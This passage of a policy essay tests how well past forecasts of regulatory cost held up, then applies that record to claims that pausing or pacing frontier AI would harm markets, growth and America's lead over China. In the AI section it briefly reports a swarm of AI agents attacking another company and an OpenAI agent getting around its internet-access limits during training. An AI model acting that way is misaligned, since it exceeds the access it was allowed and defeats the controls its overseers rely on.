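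However, the campaign group overstates its case when it claims that compliance costs have rarely, if ever, reached the agencies' own estimates. Unit costs exceeded the estimate for six of the 25 rules in Harrington's sample, published five years before the group's claim.

### How vinyl chloride came to support 2.2 million jobs

The 1974 vinyl chloride forecast was so large because it counted everything made from the gas. Exaggerating the price of equipment would not be enough to make a workplace rule look like a national disaster.

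About 6,500 people worked in the plants that produced vinyl chloride and PVC, according to the Environmental Law Reporter. Set against the 2.2 million jobs in the forecast, that is:

2,200,000 ÷ 6,500 ≈ 338 jobs for each worker in the plants

Almost all of those jobs therefore belonged to people outside the plants, who made or handled products such as pipes and records. Goodyear, the tyre company, likewise estimated that giving up PVC resin would eliminate 2,000 of its own jobs and "many times that number" among its 300 customers.

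In an invented example of the method, a chemical sells for $100 million a year. Customers turn it into parts worth $1 billion, and other companies put the parts into goods worth $10 billion. If the chemical disappears and nothing can replace it, the loss is $10 billion. If a substitute exists at twice the price, customers pay $100 million more and keep making the parts. The assumption about substitutes alone makes the first figure a hundred times the second.

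That assumption is sometimes correct. Sri Lankan farmers could not replace fertiliser, and a sudden halt in the supply of almost any industrial material would idle factories for a while. But the downstream figure measures the cost of a rule only if the rule makes the material unavailable.

The vinyl chloride rule did not. OSHA's technical consultant had forecast a total cost of $1 billion for the limit of 1 ppm. The Office of Technology Assessment later put actual spending at $228 million to $278 million, about a quarter of that, as Harrington and colleagues report. Another of the agency's consultants had thought the limit impossible to meet and estimated that looser ones would cost around $100 million a year. Researchers at the Wharton School, a business school, found that the strict limit cost about $20 million a year. Spread over the 4.6 billion pounds that the industry handled in 1974,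 according to a press report in ToxicDocs, an online archive of industry documents, that is:

$20 million ÷ 4.6 billion pounds ≈ 0.4 cents a pound

The Snell Report projected a rise of 5.3 cents a pound, though for the stricter limit OSHA first proposed. The industry raised its prices after the rule took effect, but Harrington and colleagues conclude that the forecast was too high even if those increases count as a cost.

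The saving came largely from stripping, a process that removes leftover gas from the plastic. The process was on the market within a year of the rule, and OSHA's analysts had not foreseen it.

The Vinyl Institute's *Vinyl Industry Top-line Facts* (2019) puts American output at 15 billion pounds a year and employment at 350,000, in nearly 3,000 facilities. The trade association may not count every job that the 1974 forecast included, but its employment figure is only a sixth of the number of jobs forecast to be at risk then, when output was less than a third as large.

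German industry made a similar forecast in 2002 about the EU's plan to make companies register the chemicals they sold and supply safety data on them. The Federation of German Industries published a study by Arthur D. Little, the firm that had examined the vinyl chloride shutdown 28 years earlier. In the worst of its three scenarios, called "Hurricane", Germany lost 2.35 million jobs, several times the number of people who worked in its chemical industry. Paperwork and laboratory tests could not have eliminated that many jobs. The forecast depended on companies withdrawing many substances that were not worth registering, and on the industries that used those substances then shrinking or leaving Europe.

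The EU eased the requirements for chemicals made in small quantities before it adopted the law in 2006, and it phased in registration through 2018. Employment in Germany grew during that period. The final law was milder than the version in the forecast, so the "Hurricane" scenario was not tested as worded. But a loss of millions of jobs would have been hard to miss, and the milder law caused nothing like it.

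### Biased, or only inaccurate?

Simpson, an economist at the EPA, pointed out that an unbiased estimate, one that equals the average of the possible outcomes, can still be too high most of the time. This objection applies to most of the reviews.

Suppose that rules of a certain kind cost $50 million three times in four and $250 million once in four:

average cost = (50 + 50 + 50 + 250) ÷ 4 = $100 million

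An official who knows these odds forecasts $100 million for each rule. Over four rules the forecasts and the outcomes both add up to $400 million, so the official could hardly do better. Yet three of the four forecasts are double the outcome, and the average ratio of forecast to outcome looks bad too:

average ratio = (2 + 2 + 2 + 0.4) ÷ 4 = 1.6

A reviewer who counted the overestimates, or averaged the ratios, would wrongly conclude that the official exaggerates.

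Simpson gives reasons to think that the costs of regulation are lopsided in this way. Total cost is the cost per factory multiplied by the number of factories, and on the rare occasions when both are high, the total is enormous. Engineers may also find a cheap solution most of the time and occasionally find none. But the lopsidedness he models is mild. When he multiplied two numbers, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, about 59 per cent of the results were below the average. Harrington's total costs are much more lopsided, with 12 estimates too high and 2 too low.

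The objection is weakest for industry's estimates. All 12 that Hodges collected were too high, so their total must exceed the total of the actual costs. Industry's estimates could be unbiased only if his sample happened to miss a rare and very expensive rule. If each estimate were $100 million and each actual cost $50 million, a thirteenth rule with the same estimate would have to cost $700 million to make the two totals equal.

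To test whether agencies' estimates were biased, Simpson fitted a straight line to the forecast and actual costs of 18 rules. If forecasts are right on average, the line should pass through zero and have a slope of 1. His line had a slope of 0.948 and missed zero by 0.092. Chance could explain differences this small, so he could not reject the hypothesis that the estimates were unbiased.

The test could easily miss a bias of 10 or 20 per cent, because the data are consistent with slopes from about 0.77 to 1.13. Eight of the 18 rules were Dutch ones that were unusually well documented, and only one came from the EPA. Simpson calls the 18 rules a convenience sample and warns against making much of the result.

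He thought the inaccuracy of the estimates mattered more than any bias. One of the 18 rules cost nearly five times its forecast, while another cost less than a tenth of its forecast.

### Innovation and the price of sulphur dioxide permits

Campaigners usually credit innovation when a regulation costs less than forecast, and their favourite example is sulphur dioxide, a cause of acid rain. The Clean Air Act of 1990 limited the total that American power stations could emit and let them trade one-ton permits. Early industry estimates of the cost were as high as $1,500 a ton. Permits sold for about $75 in 1997 and about $150 by the start of 1999.

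A gap of ten or twenty times exaggerates the error. Harrington and colleagues cite the economist Dallas Burtraw, who thought a forecast of $250 should be compared with a price of around $125. Another study used power stations' records to estimate that removing one more ton in 1995 cost about $180. A government-sponsored forecast had put that cost at $199 to $226.

Innovation did help. Analysts had expected scrubbers, which wash sulphur dioxide out of the smoke, to remove 80 to 85 per cent of it and to work about 85 per cent of the time. Both figures were actually around 95 per cent. Engineers found that some older boilers could burn a mixture with 40 per cent low-sulphur coal, when they had expected a limit of 5 per cent. Railway deregulation also made that coal cheaper to bring from the western states.

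The total cost was still close to the forecast. In 1990 consultants predicted that the first phase would cost $450 million to $860 million a year, and two later studies estimated the 1995 cost at $726 million and $832 million. Companies had already built expensive scrubbers, and they cut emissions by more than the law required to save permits for later. Fraas and colleagues also conclude that the early total was about what the EPA had expected, while the cost per ton was probably lower. They add that companies traded permits less than expected, and that some railways used their local monopolies to charge more for carrying low-sulphur coal.

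Forecasters can also expect too much innovation. When the EPA estimated the cost of a 2010 rule on renewable fuels, it assumed that companies would soon make large quantities of ethanol from grasses and farm waste. They didn't, and fuel suppliers had to use other biofuels. The EPA had also predicted that petrol would cost almost twice as much per gallon as ethanol by 2022, but the two prices stayed close. The rule probably cost more than the agency expected.

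### Other reasons for overestimates

Fraas and colleagues found that the EPA had overlooked or misjudged innovation for six of the 13 rules, but for eight it had misjudged what would happen without the rule, and for ten it had misjudged how companies would comply. For example, the EPA expected many carmakers to meet a limit on paint fumes by installing exhaust-cleaning equipment, but they mostly changed the paint, which was far cheaper.

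The law encourages that kind of error. An agency often has to show that companies can meet a limit with existing technology, so it chooses one and estimates its cost. Companies use that technology only if they cannot find a cheaper option, so the estimate is close to a maximum. Some officials deliberately aim for a maximum, as the EPA office that regulated industrial waste water tried to do. Agencies also have reason to fear that a judge will overturn a rule if they underestimate its cost.

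Officials add to the error in cost forecasts when they soften a rule after economists have estimated its cost. According to Harrington and colleagues, officials commonly propose a stricter rule than they expect to adopt, then relax it in response to comments. They sometimes make changes only days before publishing the final rule, without asking the agency's economists to recalculate the cost.

Weak compliance can also make a rule seem less costly than it is. OSHA expected industry to spend $150 million on equipment to keep lead out of factory air, but companies had spent only $20 million by 1994. They relied mainly on protective gear and better hygiene instead. Workers' exposure fell, but the air that year still contained more lead than the rule allowed.

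The remaining cause is that low estimates are more likely to be corrected than high ones. If an agency's estimate is far too low, worried companies point this out, but nobody has much reason to complain about one that is too high. Suppose an agency drafts ten estimates, five too high and five too low, and corrects four of the low ones after companies object. The published set then has five estimates too high, one too low and four about right, even though the original errors were balanced. Harrington and colleagues found a similar pattern for total costs. In the case of formaldehyde, OSHA overlooked a cheap substitute and estimated nearly twice the actual cost for foundries. The researchers suspect that OSHA would have noticed this mistake if it had made the rule look too cheap.

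Public projects suggest that this pressure matters. Governments are notorious for underestimating the cost of railways and weapons, even though engineers innovate there too. The difference may be in who has a reason to object. An agency and its contractor both want a project to go ahead, so neither gains from pointing out that the estimate is too low, whereas a company facing a new regulation gains a great deal from doing so.

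### What the samples leave out

All of these figures depend on someone having measured the outcome, which happens mostly where data are plentiful. Eleven of the 28 studies Fraas and colleagues used are about the sulphur dioxide programme. Eight of the 25 rules in Harrington's sample rely on permits or charges, although such rules are a tiny share of all regulation. Agencies overestimated the cost of at least seven of those eight. Harrington and colleagues admit that they may have picked rules that were especially prone to overestimates.

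The reviews also count mainly what companies spend on compliance, which can be a poor measure of what a rule costs them. Harrington and colleagues mention studies that compared factories' reported spending on pollution control with their total costs. In one study of the steel industry, an extra dollar of reported spending was associated with up to $12 of extra cost, which, if correct, means that compliance figures miss most of the burden on that industry. In another study, covering 11 industries, an extra dollar was associated with only 80 cents of extra cost, which suggests that companies recovered part of the money through savings elsewhere. If that result is typical, compliance figures slightly overstate the burden.

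The comparisons also seldom include factory closures or job losses. Harrington and colleagues think environmental rules have probably caused few of these, but they describe an EPA rule on coke oven emissions that seems to have contributed to rising coke imports, moving some production and pollution abroad.

The reviews leave out forgone benefits almost entirely. Fraas and colleagues report that when the EPA limited pollution from paper mills, the mills' capital costs were 55 per cent lower than the agency had forecast. Some mills had avoided buying equipment by making less bleached paper. That may have been the cheapest way to comply, but the capital cost figure leaves out whatever the mills and their customers lost by the change.

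The reviews also leave out rules that governments abandoned, so they miss any accurate warnings that stopped those rules. But governments may have abandoned some rules because of badly inflated forecasts, in which case the reviews understate how much forecasters exaggerate.

Finally, the samples contain few outright bans. Apart from the phase-out of CFCs, the bans in Harrington's sample were mostly on pesticides, and one of them turned out worse than the government had forecast. In 1988 the EPA estimated that a complete ban on aldicarb, an insecticide, would cost $135 million. It correctly predicted which substitutes farmers would use but overestimated how well they would work. Potatoes accounted for only 15 per cent of aldicarb use, yet a virus that spread through the potato crop may alone have caused losses of more than $100 million. The EPA let farmers in some places use aldicarb again.

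Neither Harrington's sample nor that of Fraas and colleagues includes a pause on developing a new technology. Companies might spend almost nothing to comply with a pause, and nearly all of its cost would be forgone benefits.

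## Forecasts of harm from restricting AI

Much of the debate about restricting AI concerns slowing or pausing its development. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing capability gains in frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors and that a swarm of agents from his competitor OpenAI had attacked another company, Hugging Face, that summer. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly agreed with him, but President Trump did not.

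Opponents of restriction make four main forecasts: laws will drive out companies and end open models, a slowdown will crash the markets and the economy, China will take the lead, and delay will reduce growth and lead to deaths. The restrictions they discuss range from publishing a safety plan to halting all research. In November, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, so a forecast about a halt does not apply to his proposal.

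### Laws that drive out companies and open models

California's bill SB 1047 drew the best-known warnings. Under the bill, developers of models that cost over $100 million to train would have had to write safety plans and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over disasters. In August 2024 OpenAI told the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that it would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist with her own AI company, worried that the bill would hurt open models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so a company held responsible for such copies might stop publishing its models.

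The final text limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control, though developers would still have had some responsibility for altered versions. Anthropic, which would have been subject to the bill, thought the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Wiener also pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California. A company that moved to Texas would have escaped it only by giving up its Californian customers. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, so the forecast was *not tested*.

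A year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* calls duties of this kind "relatively cheap asks". OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco. NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that venture capital funding in the United States topped $400 billion in the first half of 2026, and that almost all of it went to AI-related start-ups. We can't tell from a national figure whether California would have received more without the law, but this one is hard to reconcile with an exodus of investors.

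SB 53 may have done little harm partly because it changed little. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with the law and kept a separate one, and takes this as a sign that companies will treat such filings as a formality. If companies can comply by writing an extra document, the law's effects are weak evidence of what a stricter law would do.

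In June 2023 more than 150 executives, from companies such as Siemens, Renault and Airbus, warned that the European Union's draft AI Act could lead innovative companies to move abroad and investors to withdraw their money. Sam Altman had said a month earlier that OpenAI might have to stop operating in Europe if it could not comply, but he withdrew the threat within days. The law came into force in August 2024, and its duties for the makers of general-purpose models began a year later. OpenAI signed the EU's code of practice for those duties and still serves Europe. The French company Mistral, which publishes open models, raised €1.7 billion in September 2025.

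Europeans have missed some products. In 2024 Meta withheld from the EU an open model that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation. The dispute was mainly about training on Europeans' personal data, so it is better evidence about the data protection law than about the AI Act. Nobody can count the AI products that companies decided not to build, or the apps that developers never launched because of the data protection law. The AI Act's most expensive duties, for high-risk uses such as hiring, were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and they remain untested. So far the AI Act has probably done real harm short of ruin, though the evidence for even that is thin.

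The forecast that Western laws will end open models is also weak because most leading Chinese AI companies publish their best models for anyone to use, according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. A Californian law would not stop them, but the Chinese government might. On 16 October 2026, its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including AI models, to its list of restricted and banned exports, and required exporters to register in the meantime. The effect on open models is still uncertain because it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

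### A crash in the markets and the economy

Anthony Saglimbene, chief market strategist at the investment firm Ameriprise, told NDTV in September 2026 that a slowdown in AI development could be a "severe headwind" for a stock market so dependent on AI. He said that if development slows, spending on data centres probably will too, and investors will then expect lower profits from every company that supplies them.

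A great deal of money depends on AI. Bloomberg Economics estimated that AI-related investment accounted for about half of the roughly 2 per cent growth in American output over the previous year. Companies in the S&P 500 share index had gained nearly $33 trillion in value since late 2022, most of it at companies connected with AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were expected to invest more than $1 trillion in 2027, increasingly with borrowed money.

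On 29 August, two weeks before Amodei's essay, Torsten Slok, chief economist at Apollo Global Management, wrote that the Nasdaq 100, an index of mostly technology shares, could fall by as much as 50 per cent if AI spending failed to pay for itself. This is the most alarming figure in the debate, but Slok was not forecasting the effects of restriction, and AI spending could fail to pay for itself without it.

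Share prices did weaken after the essay. An index of chipmakers' shares had been recovering from a summer fall, and NDTV reports that the argument over pacing helped to end the recovery. In late September the index was 19 per cent below its June peak. But it had doubled earlier in the year:

level compared with the start of the year = 2 × 0.81 = 1.62

Chip shares were therefore still about 62 per cent higher than in January. Much of the market trouble also came before Amodei's essay. The Nasdaq 100 had lost 11 per cent between early June and late July, and interest rates on American government debt had recently passed 5 per cent for the first time since 2007. Attributing the whole 19 per cent fall to the call for pacing repeats the before-and-after mistake.

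Share prices can also fall sharply without a similar fall in output, because they reflect the profits that investors expect in future, not what people produce now. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model, and Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, lost almost $600 billion of market value in a day, the largest such loss in American history, but its sales kept growing. After the dot-com boom the Nasdaq Composite lost more than three-quarters of its value, yet American output fell by less than 1 per cent in the recession of 2001.

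Output could still suffer. AI investment adds to growth only while it is rising, so if it added about 1 percentage point to growth of 2 per cent:

growth if AI investment stops rising = 2 − 1 = 1 per cent

growth if it falls by as much as it rose = 2 − 1 − 1 = 0 per cent

The second outcome is a stagnant economy, which would become a recession if people also spent less because their shares had lost value. If shares lost $10 trillion in value and people spent 3 cents less a year for each dollar lost, annual spending would fall by $300 billion, about 1 per cent of American output. But many of the chips come from abroad, so part of the fall in investment would be a fall in imports, which does not reduce American output. Debt is the greater danger, because the four companies have almost $2.4 trillion of commitments for leases, energy and similar costs, and a default on debts of that size could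 spread losses well beyond the stock market.

The best reply to the forecast is that companies can slow AI development without leaving chips idle. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose moving computing power from research on more capable models to other uses. In their example, a company cuts that research from 64 per cent of its computing power to 19 per cent and raises the share used to serve customers from 19 per cent to 51 per cent. They estimate very roughly that capping the research share at 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

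This would keep data centres busy but might not keep share prices up. The company would have to find customers for 2.7 times as much computing, probably by cutting its prices, and the more powerful models its investors paid for would arrive later. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter worldwide halt and acknowledges that it would impose costs on financial markets. The forecast that a binding slowdown would lower AI share prices is therefore believable, but the forecast that output would collapse is much less so. Both are *not tested*, because no government has imposed a binding slowdown.

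### Losing the lead to China

President Trump said of Amodei's proposal that "the only one that is happy about it is China", but China's foreign ministry also rejected it. According to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushing to regulate would mean losing "the race to China", which he called a threat to every American. 80,000 Hours reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts".

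Amodei partly agrees with them. In an earlier interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, he called the argument that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct". For this reason, his September essay said that democracies can slow down only by as much as their companies lead, or else projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party that have not slowed down "will pull ahead". Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, quotes the passage and reports that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough.

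The limit seems to imply that a country with a seven-month lead can delay for seven months without falling behind, which is true only if China keeps its present speed while the United States slows down. In *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue that the relevant figure is how large the gap would be during a slowdown.

The most detailed attempt to answer that question is an analysis in ChinaTalk. It starts from an estimate by the research institute Epoch that Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often use their best models internally before releasing them. The analysis then estimates how far behind China would be if its companies could not follow American work. It uses an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the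 leading American labs have 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. That advantage alone should give the American labs a lead of about 13 months.

Chinese companies recover about half of this through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a more capable one. They also benefit from waiting, because American companies pay high prices for new training data that later sells for much less, and publish results that show which methods work. The analysis calls this "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

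Its conclusion about limits on inputs, such as computing power for research, is that they would cost the United States part of its lead but probably not all of it. Some arithmetic with the think tank's figures shows why. Sixteen times the computing power is four doublings. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time:

lead from each doubling = 13 ÷ 4 ≈ 3.3 months

lead now = 13 − 6.5 = 6.5 months

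lead if American labs give up half their research computing = 6.5 − 3.3 = 3.2 months

Giving up half would therefore halve the lead. Giving up three-quarters would eliminate it, unless Chinese companies also progressed more slowly. They probably would, because weaker American models would leave them less to copy or steal. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in favour of acting alone.

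The forecast for release delays is more favourable. If American companies held back each new model for another six months, Chinese companies would have to wait about six months longer for new models to learn from, so ChinaTalk expects the true gap to stay about the same or even grow. But a release delay does not slow the internal progress that worries Amodei, and it does not stop spies from stealing a model before its release.

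How much Chinese companies still gain from distillation is uncertain. Anthropic's own early evidence suggests that its safeguards have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, though the company expects distillers to find ways around them. Coding will be especially hard to protect, because a model's actions stay visible even when the company hides its reasoning. If the safeguards work, China will fall further behind whether or not the United States slows down. A slowdown would then do less to hold China back, but the United States could slow down for longer without losing its lead.

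### A model of a paused leader

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economics paper, works out how long a leader that stops could stay ahead. The model begins when AI can automate the engineering of machine learning and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field, which takes 18 months at full speed. A follower starts six months behind. Each month it progresses through its own research and through diffusion, which closes about a tenth of the remaining gap. With capability measured from 0 at the first milestone to 1 at the second, the follower's progress at the start is:

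own research ≈ 0.0014 a month

diffusion = 0.106 × 0.058 ≈ 0.0062 a month

share from diffusion = 0.0062 ÷ 0.0076 ≈ 81 per cent

The follower takes 12 months to catch a halted leader. It would take under eight if it kept up that speed, but diffusion slows as the gap closes because there is less left to copy.

The 12-month catch-up time is an assumption. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours pacing, and chose the model's other numbers to fit them. The 81 per cent follows from those two judgments, not from measurement, and Gan describes the numbers as a scenario. Scher and colleagues are less optimistic. They think the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months if the United States paused alone.

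| Estimate | Months | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag behind released American models | About 7 | Epoch's comparison of models |
| China's lag if it could not follow American work | 13–14 | Computing power, in ChinaTalk |
| Time to catch a halted American frontier | About 6 | Judgment, in Scher and colleagues |
| Time to catch a halted American frontier | 12 | Assumption, in Gan |

Parts of Gan's model support the people who fear China. Some domestic rules, including a monthly ceiling on risk, lower the leader's chance of catastrophe but raise the world's, because they slow the leader late in the process and let the follower catch up when AI is most dangerous. Progress is also fastest at the end. The leader needs about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish, so when it finishes, a country six months behind has covered less than half the distance. In such a contest, a small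 lead could matter far more than it did with supersonic airliners.

The model also explains why an agreement with China might not last. Computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months to catch the leader. In the paper's main example, monitoring becomes too expensive to hold the agreement together after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to 32 months, and doubling it rules out cooperation from the start. The AI Futures Project has proposed a joint pause of five years.

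Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, is more optimistic because he sees computing power as America's real advantage. He estimates that the US as a whole has nine times as much of it as China. Research speed rises more slowly than computing power, so he thinks a leading American lab with 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese rival might do research about 1.9 times as fast. The American lab could then match its rival's pace with a fraction of its own chips and use the rest for safety. His argument fails if export controls on chips fail, or if China pools its computing power and American companies do not.

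Some people fear China for other reasons, such as its supply of electricity and scientists. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that it cannot turn that power into AI without enough advanced chips. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025.

The forecast that China would take the lead is *not tested*. The evidence suggests that the United States could slow down somewhat without losing its lead, but nearly all of it comes from models and estimates by people who favour pacing or are open to it. The evidence gives much less support to the idea that the United States could keep its lead through a long halt that it undertook alone.

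### Lost growth and lost lives

The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that any deceleration of AI "will cost lives". Amodei wants to slow AI development but accepts much of this reasoning. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Some people go further and argue that a pause would halt most future growth. Their argument needs four premises:

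- Growth in rich countries depends on new ideas, which are becoming harder to find.
- AI can do research and other work itself, and so remove the shortage of people to find them.
- Nothing else will do this soon.
- A pause would cancel these gains and not merely postpone them.

The premise about ideas has good support. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the productivity of American research halves about every 13 years. The premises about AI are plausible but unproven. Bloomberg's estimate that AI accounts for half of American growth is not evidence for them, because it measures spending on things like data centres, not what people produce with AI. The last premise is the weakest, because a temporary pause only postpones the gains, and companies can keep finding uses for existing models in the meantime.

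Postponement can still be very expensive. Suppose that AI would raise growth from 2 per cent a year to 5 per cent, and that a pause delays the change by a year:

income compared with no pause = 1.02 ÷ 1.05 = 0.971

A one-year pause would leave people about 3 per cent poorer in every later year than they would otherwise have been. That is about $900 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion, and a larger share of income than Sri Lanka is estimated to have lost through its fertiliser ban. A ten-year pause would leave people about 25 per cent poorer. If AI raised growth by only half a percentage point, a one-year pause would leave them about 0.5 per cent poorer.

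A similar calculation applies to lives. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, and a pause postponed all of that by a year, about 6 million people would die whom AI would have saved. The delay might also lower the risk that AI kills everyone. Counting only the 8 billion people alive now:

reduction in risk that would balance the loss = 6 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.075 percentage points

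Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 per cent. At that level of risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile if it removed even a small part of the risk, but at a risk of one in 10,000, the delay would not be justified on these grounds even if it removed the risk entirely. Like the earlier estimate for a delayed drug, both calculations assume that research is what limits progress, so they may overstate the loss from delay.

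The value of a pause therefore depends largely on how much safer AI becomes during it. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, shows how much depends on this judgment. In this second model, a regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay AI by no more than 12 months, the time Gan assumes a rival needs to catch up. The model represents the rival only by that deadline, so the rival does not react to anything.

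Before the final and most dangerous model arrives, safety research has to cut its risk to about one fifty-seventh. With all computing power devoted to safety, that takes at least 17.2 months at the rate of progress the model assumes. The regulator has 30 months, the 18 needed at full speed plus the year of delay:

slowest safety research that could keep both promises = 17.2 ÷ 30 = 0.57 of the assumed rate

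If safety research is less productive than that, no policy can keep both promises. Under one policy that keeps them, a lab first works only on safety and then resumes development. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 per cent to 8 per cent. Customers lose 13 per cent of the value of AI services over five years, including everything they would have received in the first two years.

The 75 per cent figure is another judgment by the AI Futures Project. A reader who assumes a much lower risk would expect the same loss to customers but a much smaller benefit. A pause may also delay a lab less than it seems to, because in Gan's model computing power keeps growing during the pause. A lab that starts a year late can therefore follow its original path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half.

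### Nvidia's warnings about chip exports

The United States limited exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, warned in the *Financial Times* in May 2023 that the dispute over chips risked "enormous damage" to American technology companies. He also said that if China could not buy American chips, it would build its own.

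Export controls cost Nvidia sales but did not ruin it. In 2025 it took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for chips designed for China that it could no longer sell there. But its total revenue grew from about $27 billion to an estimated $410 billion in four years, according to NDTV. Nvidia might have grown even faster with full access to China. If China would otherwise have supplied a fifth of its sales, for example, revenue could have been about $510 billion. That probably exaggerates the loss, because Nvidia often could not make enough chips and sold to other customers what it could not sell in China.

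Huang's prediction about China has partly come true. Alibaba's chief executive says the company is training its next models on its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Zhipu and DeepSeek are working with the Chinese chipmaker Huawei. But in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, firmly rejects Huang's claim that China is "nanoseconds behind" in making chips. Four years after the first controls, Chinese developers still wanted Nvidia's chips enough to rent them abroad.

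In November 2026 the American government moved to stop Chinese companies from renting AI chips abroad. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to provide chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips abroad make up a fifth of China's computing power for AI, and a third of what it can use to train the most advanced models. The article questions whether the Commerce Department will enforce the rule. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

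Forecasts of harm to Chinese companies followed the American measures within days. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the short-term effect as a "total lockdown". Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its computing power abroad. Zhipu's next flagship model is also late, but it was already behind schedule before the rule, partly because American companies had made distillation harder, according to sources cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*.

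Export controls are only a partial test of forecasts about restricting AI. An American company lost some customers because of them but remained free to develop better chips and sell them elsewhere, whereas a limit on American AI research would restrict development itself. Still, China has not been able to replace the best American chips quickly, which supports the claim that the United States has some time to spare.

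### The training pauses of August and September 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic halted some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, one of OpenAI's agents got around the limits on its internet access during training. The company paused other training of its most capable models and cancelled a planned release.

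Neither company collapsed, and American models did not lose their lead. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, pauses and the cancelled release delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. He suggests that a steadier pace might have avoided some of these setbacks and taken no longer overall. That may be true, but testing it would require the companies to slow down for a long period.

Pauses of a few weeks are weak evidence about the effects of a long mandatory one. The companies chose what to pause and when, and could resume at any time. They kept their staff and continued serving customers. Investors expected training to resume and had little reason to revalue the whole industry. A two-week delay also makes little difference to a lead of six or seven months. During a two-year pause, researchers might leave for countries without the restriction, lenders might refuse to finance new data centres,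 and Chinese companies would have time to catch up.

A company that pauses by itself can lose customers to its competitors, but a mandatory pause would stop them all at once. The commercial damage to each company might therefore grow more slowly than the length of the pause suggests. However, a law that applied only in the United States would not stop a competitor in China.

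## How much the record should change belief in a forecast about AI

The training pauses of 2026 were too short to test a forecast of ruin, so anyone judging such a forecast about AI has to reason from other technologies. The table compares twelve earlier restrictions that took effect in some form. None led to ruin on the scale people had predicted.

| Restriction | Who warned, and their stake | Breadth | Notice | Substitutes | Were rivals bound? | Easy to reverse? | What followed |
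|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride limit | Manufacturers, direct | One workplace hazard | 11 months | Cleaner process | American plants only | Yes | Little cost |
| Car exhaust limits | Carmakers, direct | All new cars | Four years, then delays | Converters, almost ready | All sellers in the US | Yes | Real cost. Original limits not tested |
| CFC phase-out | Producers and users, direct | One family of chemicals | Eight years | For most uses | Yes, by treaty | Slowly | Real cost |
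| Cambridge moratorium | Scientists, their own work | One city | Almost none | Working elsewhere | No | Yes | Little cost |
| Stem cell funding limits | Scientists, their own work | Federal money for new cell lines | None | Private money | No | Yes, by a president | Real loss |
| End of the SST | Officials and industry, direct | One aircraft | Three months | Ordinary airliners | No | With difficulty | Some lost jobs. Trade forecast not tested |
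| Partial test ban | Weapons scientists, professional | Tests above ground | Weeks | Underground tests | Soviet Union yes, China no | Yes | Little cost |
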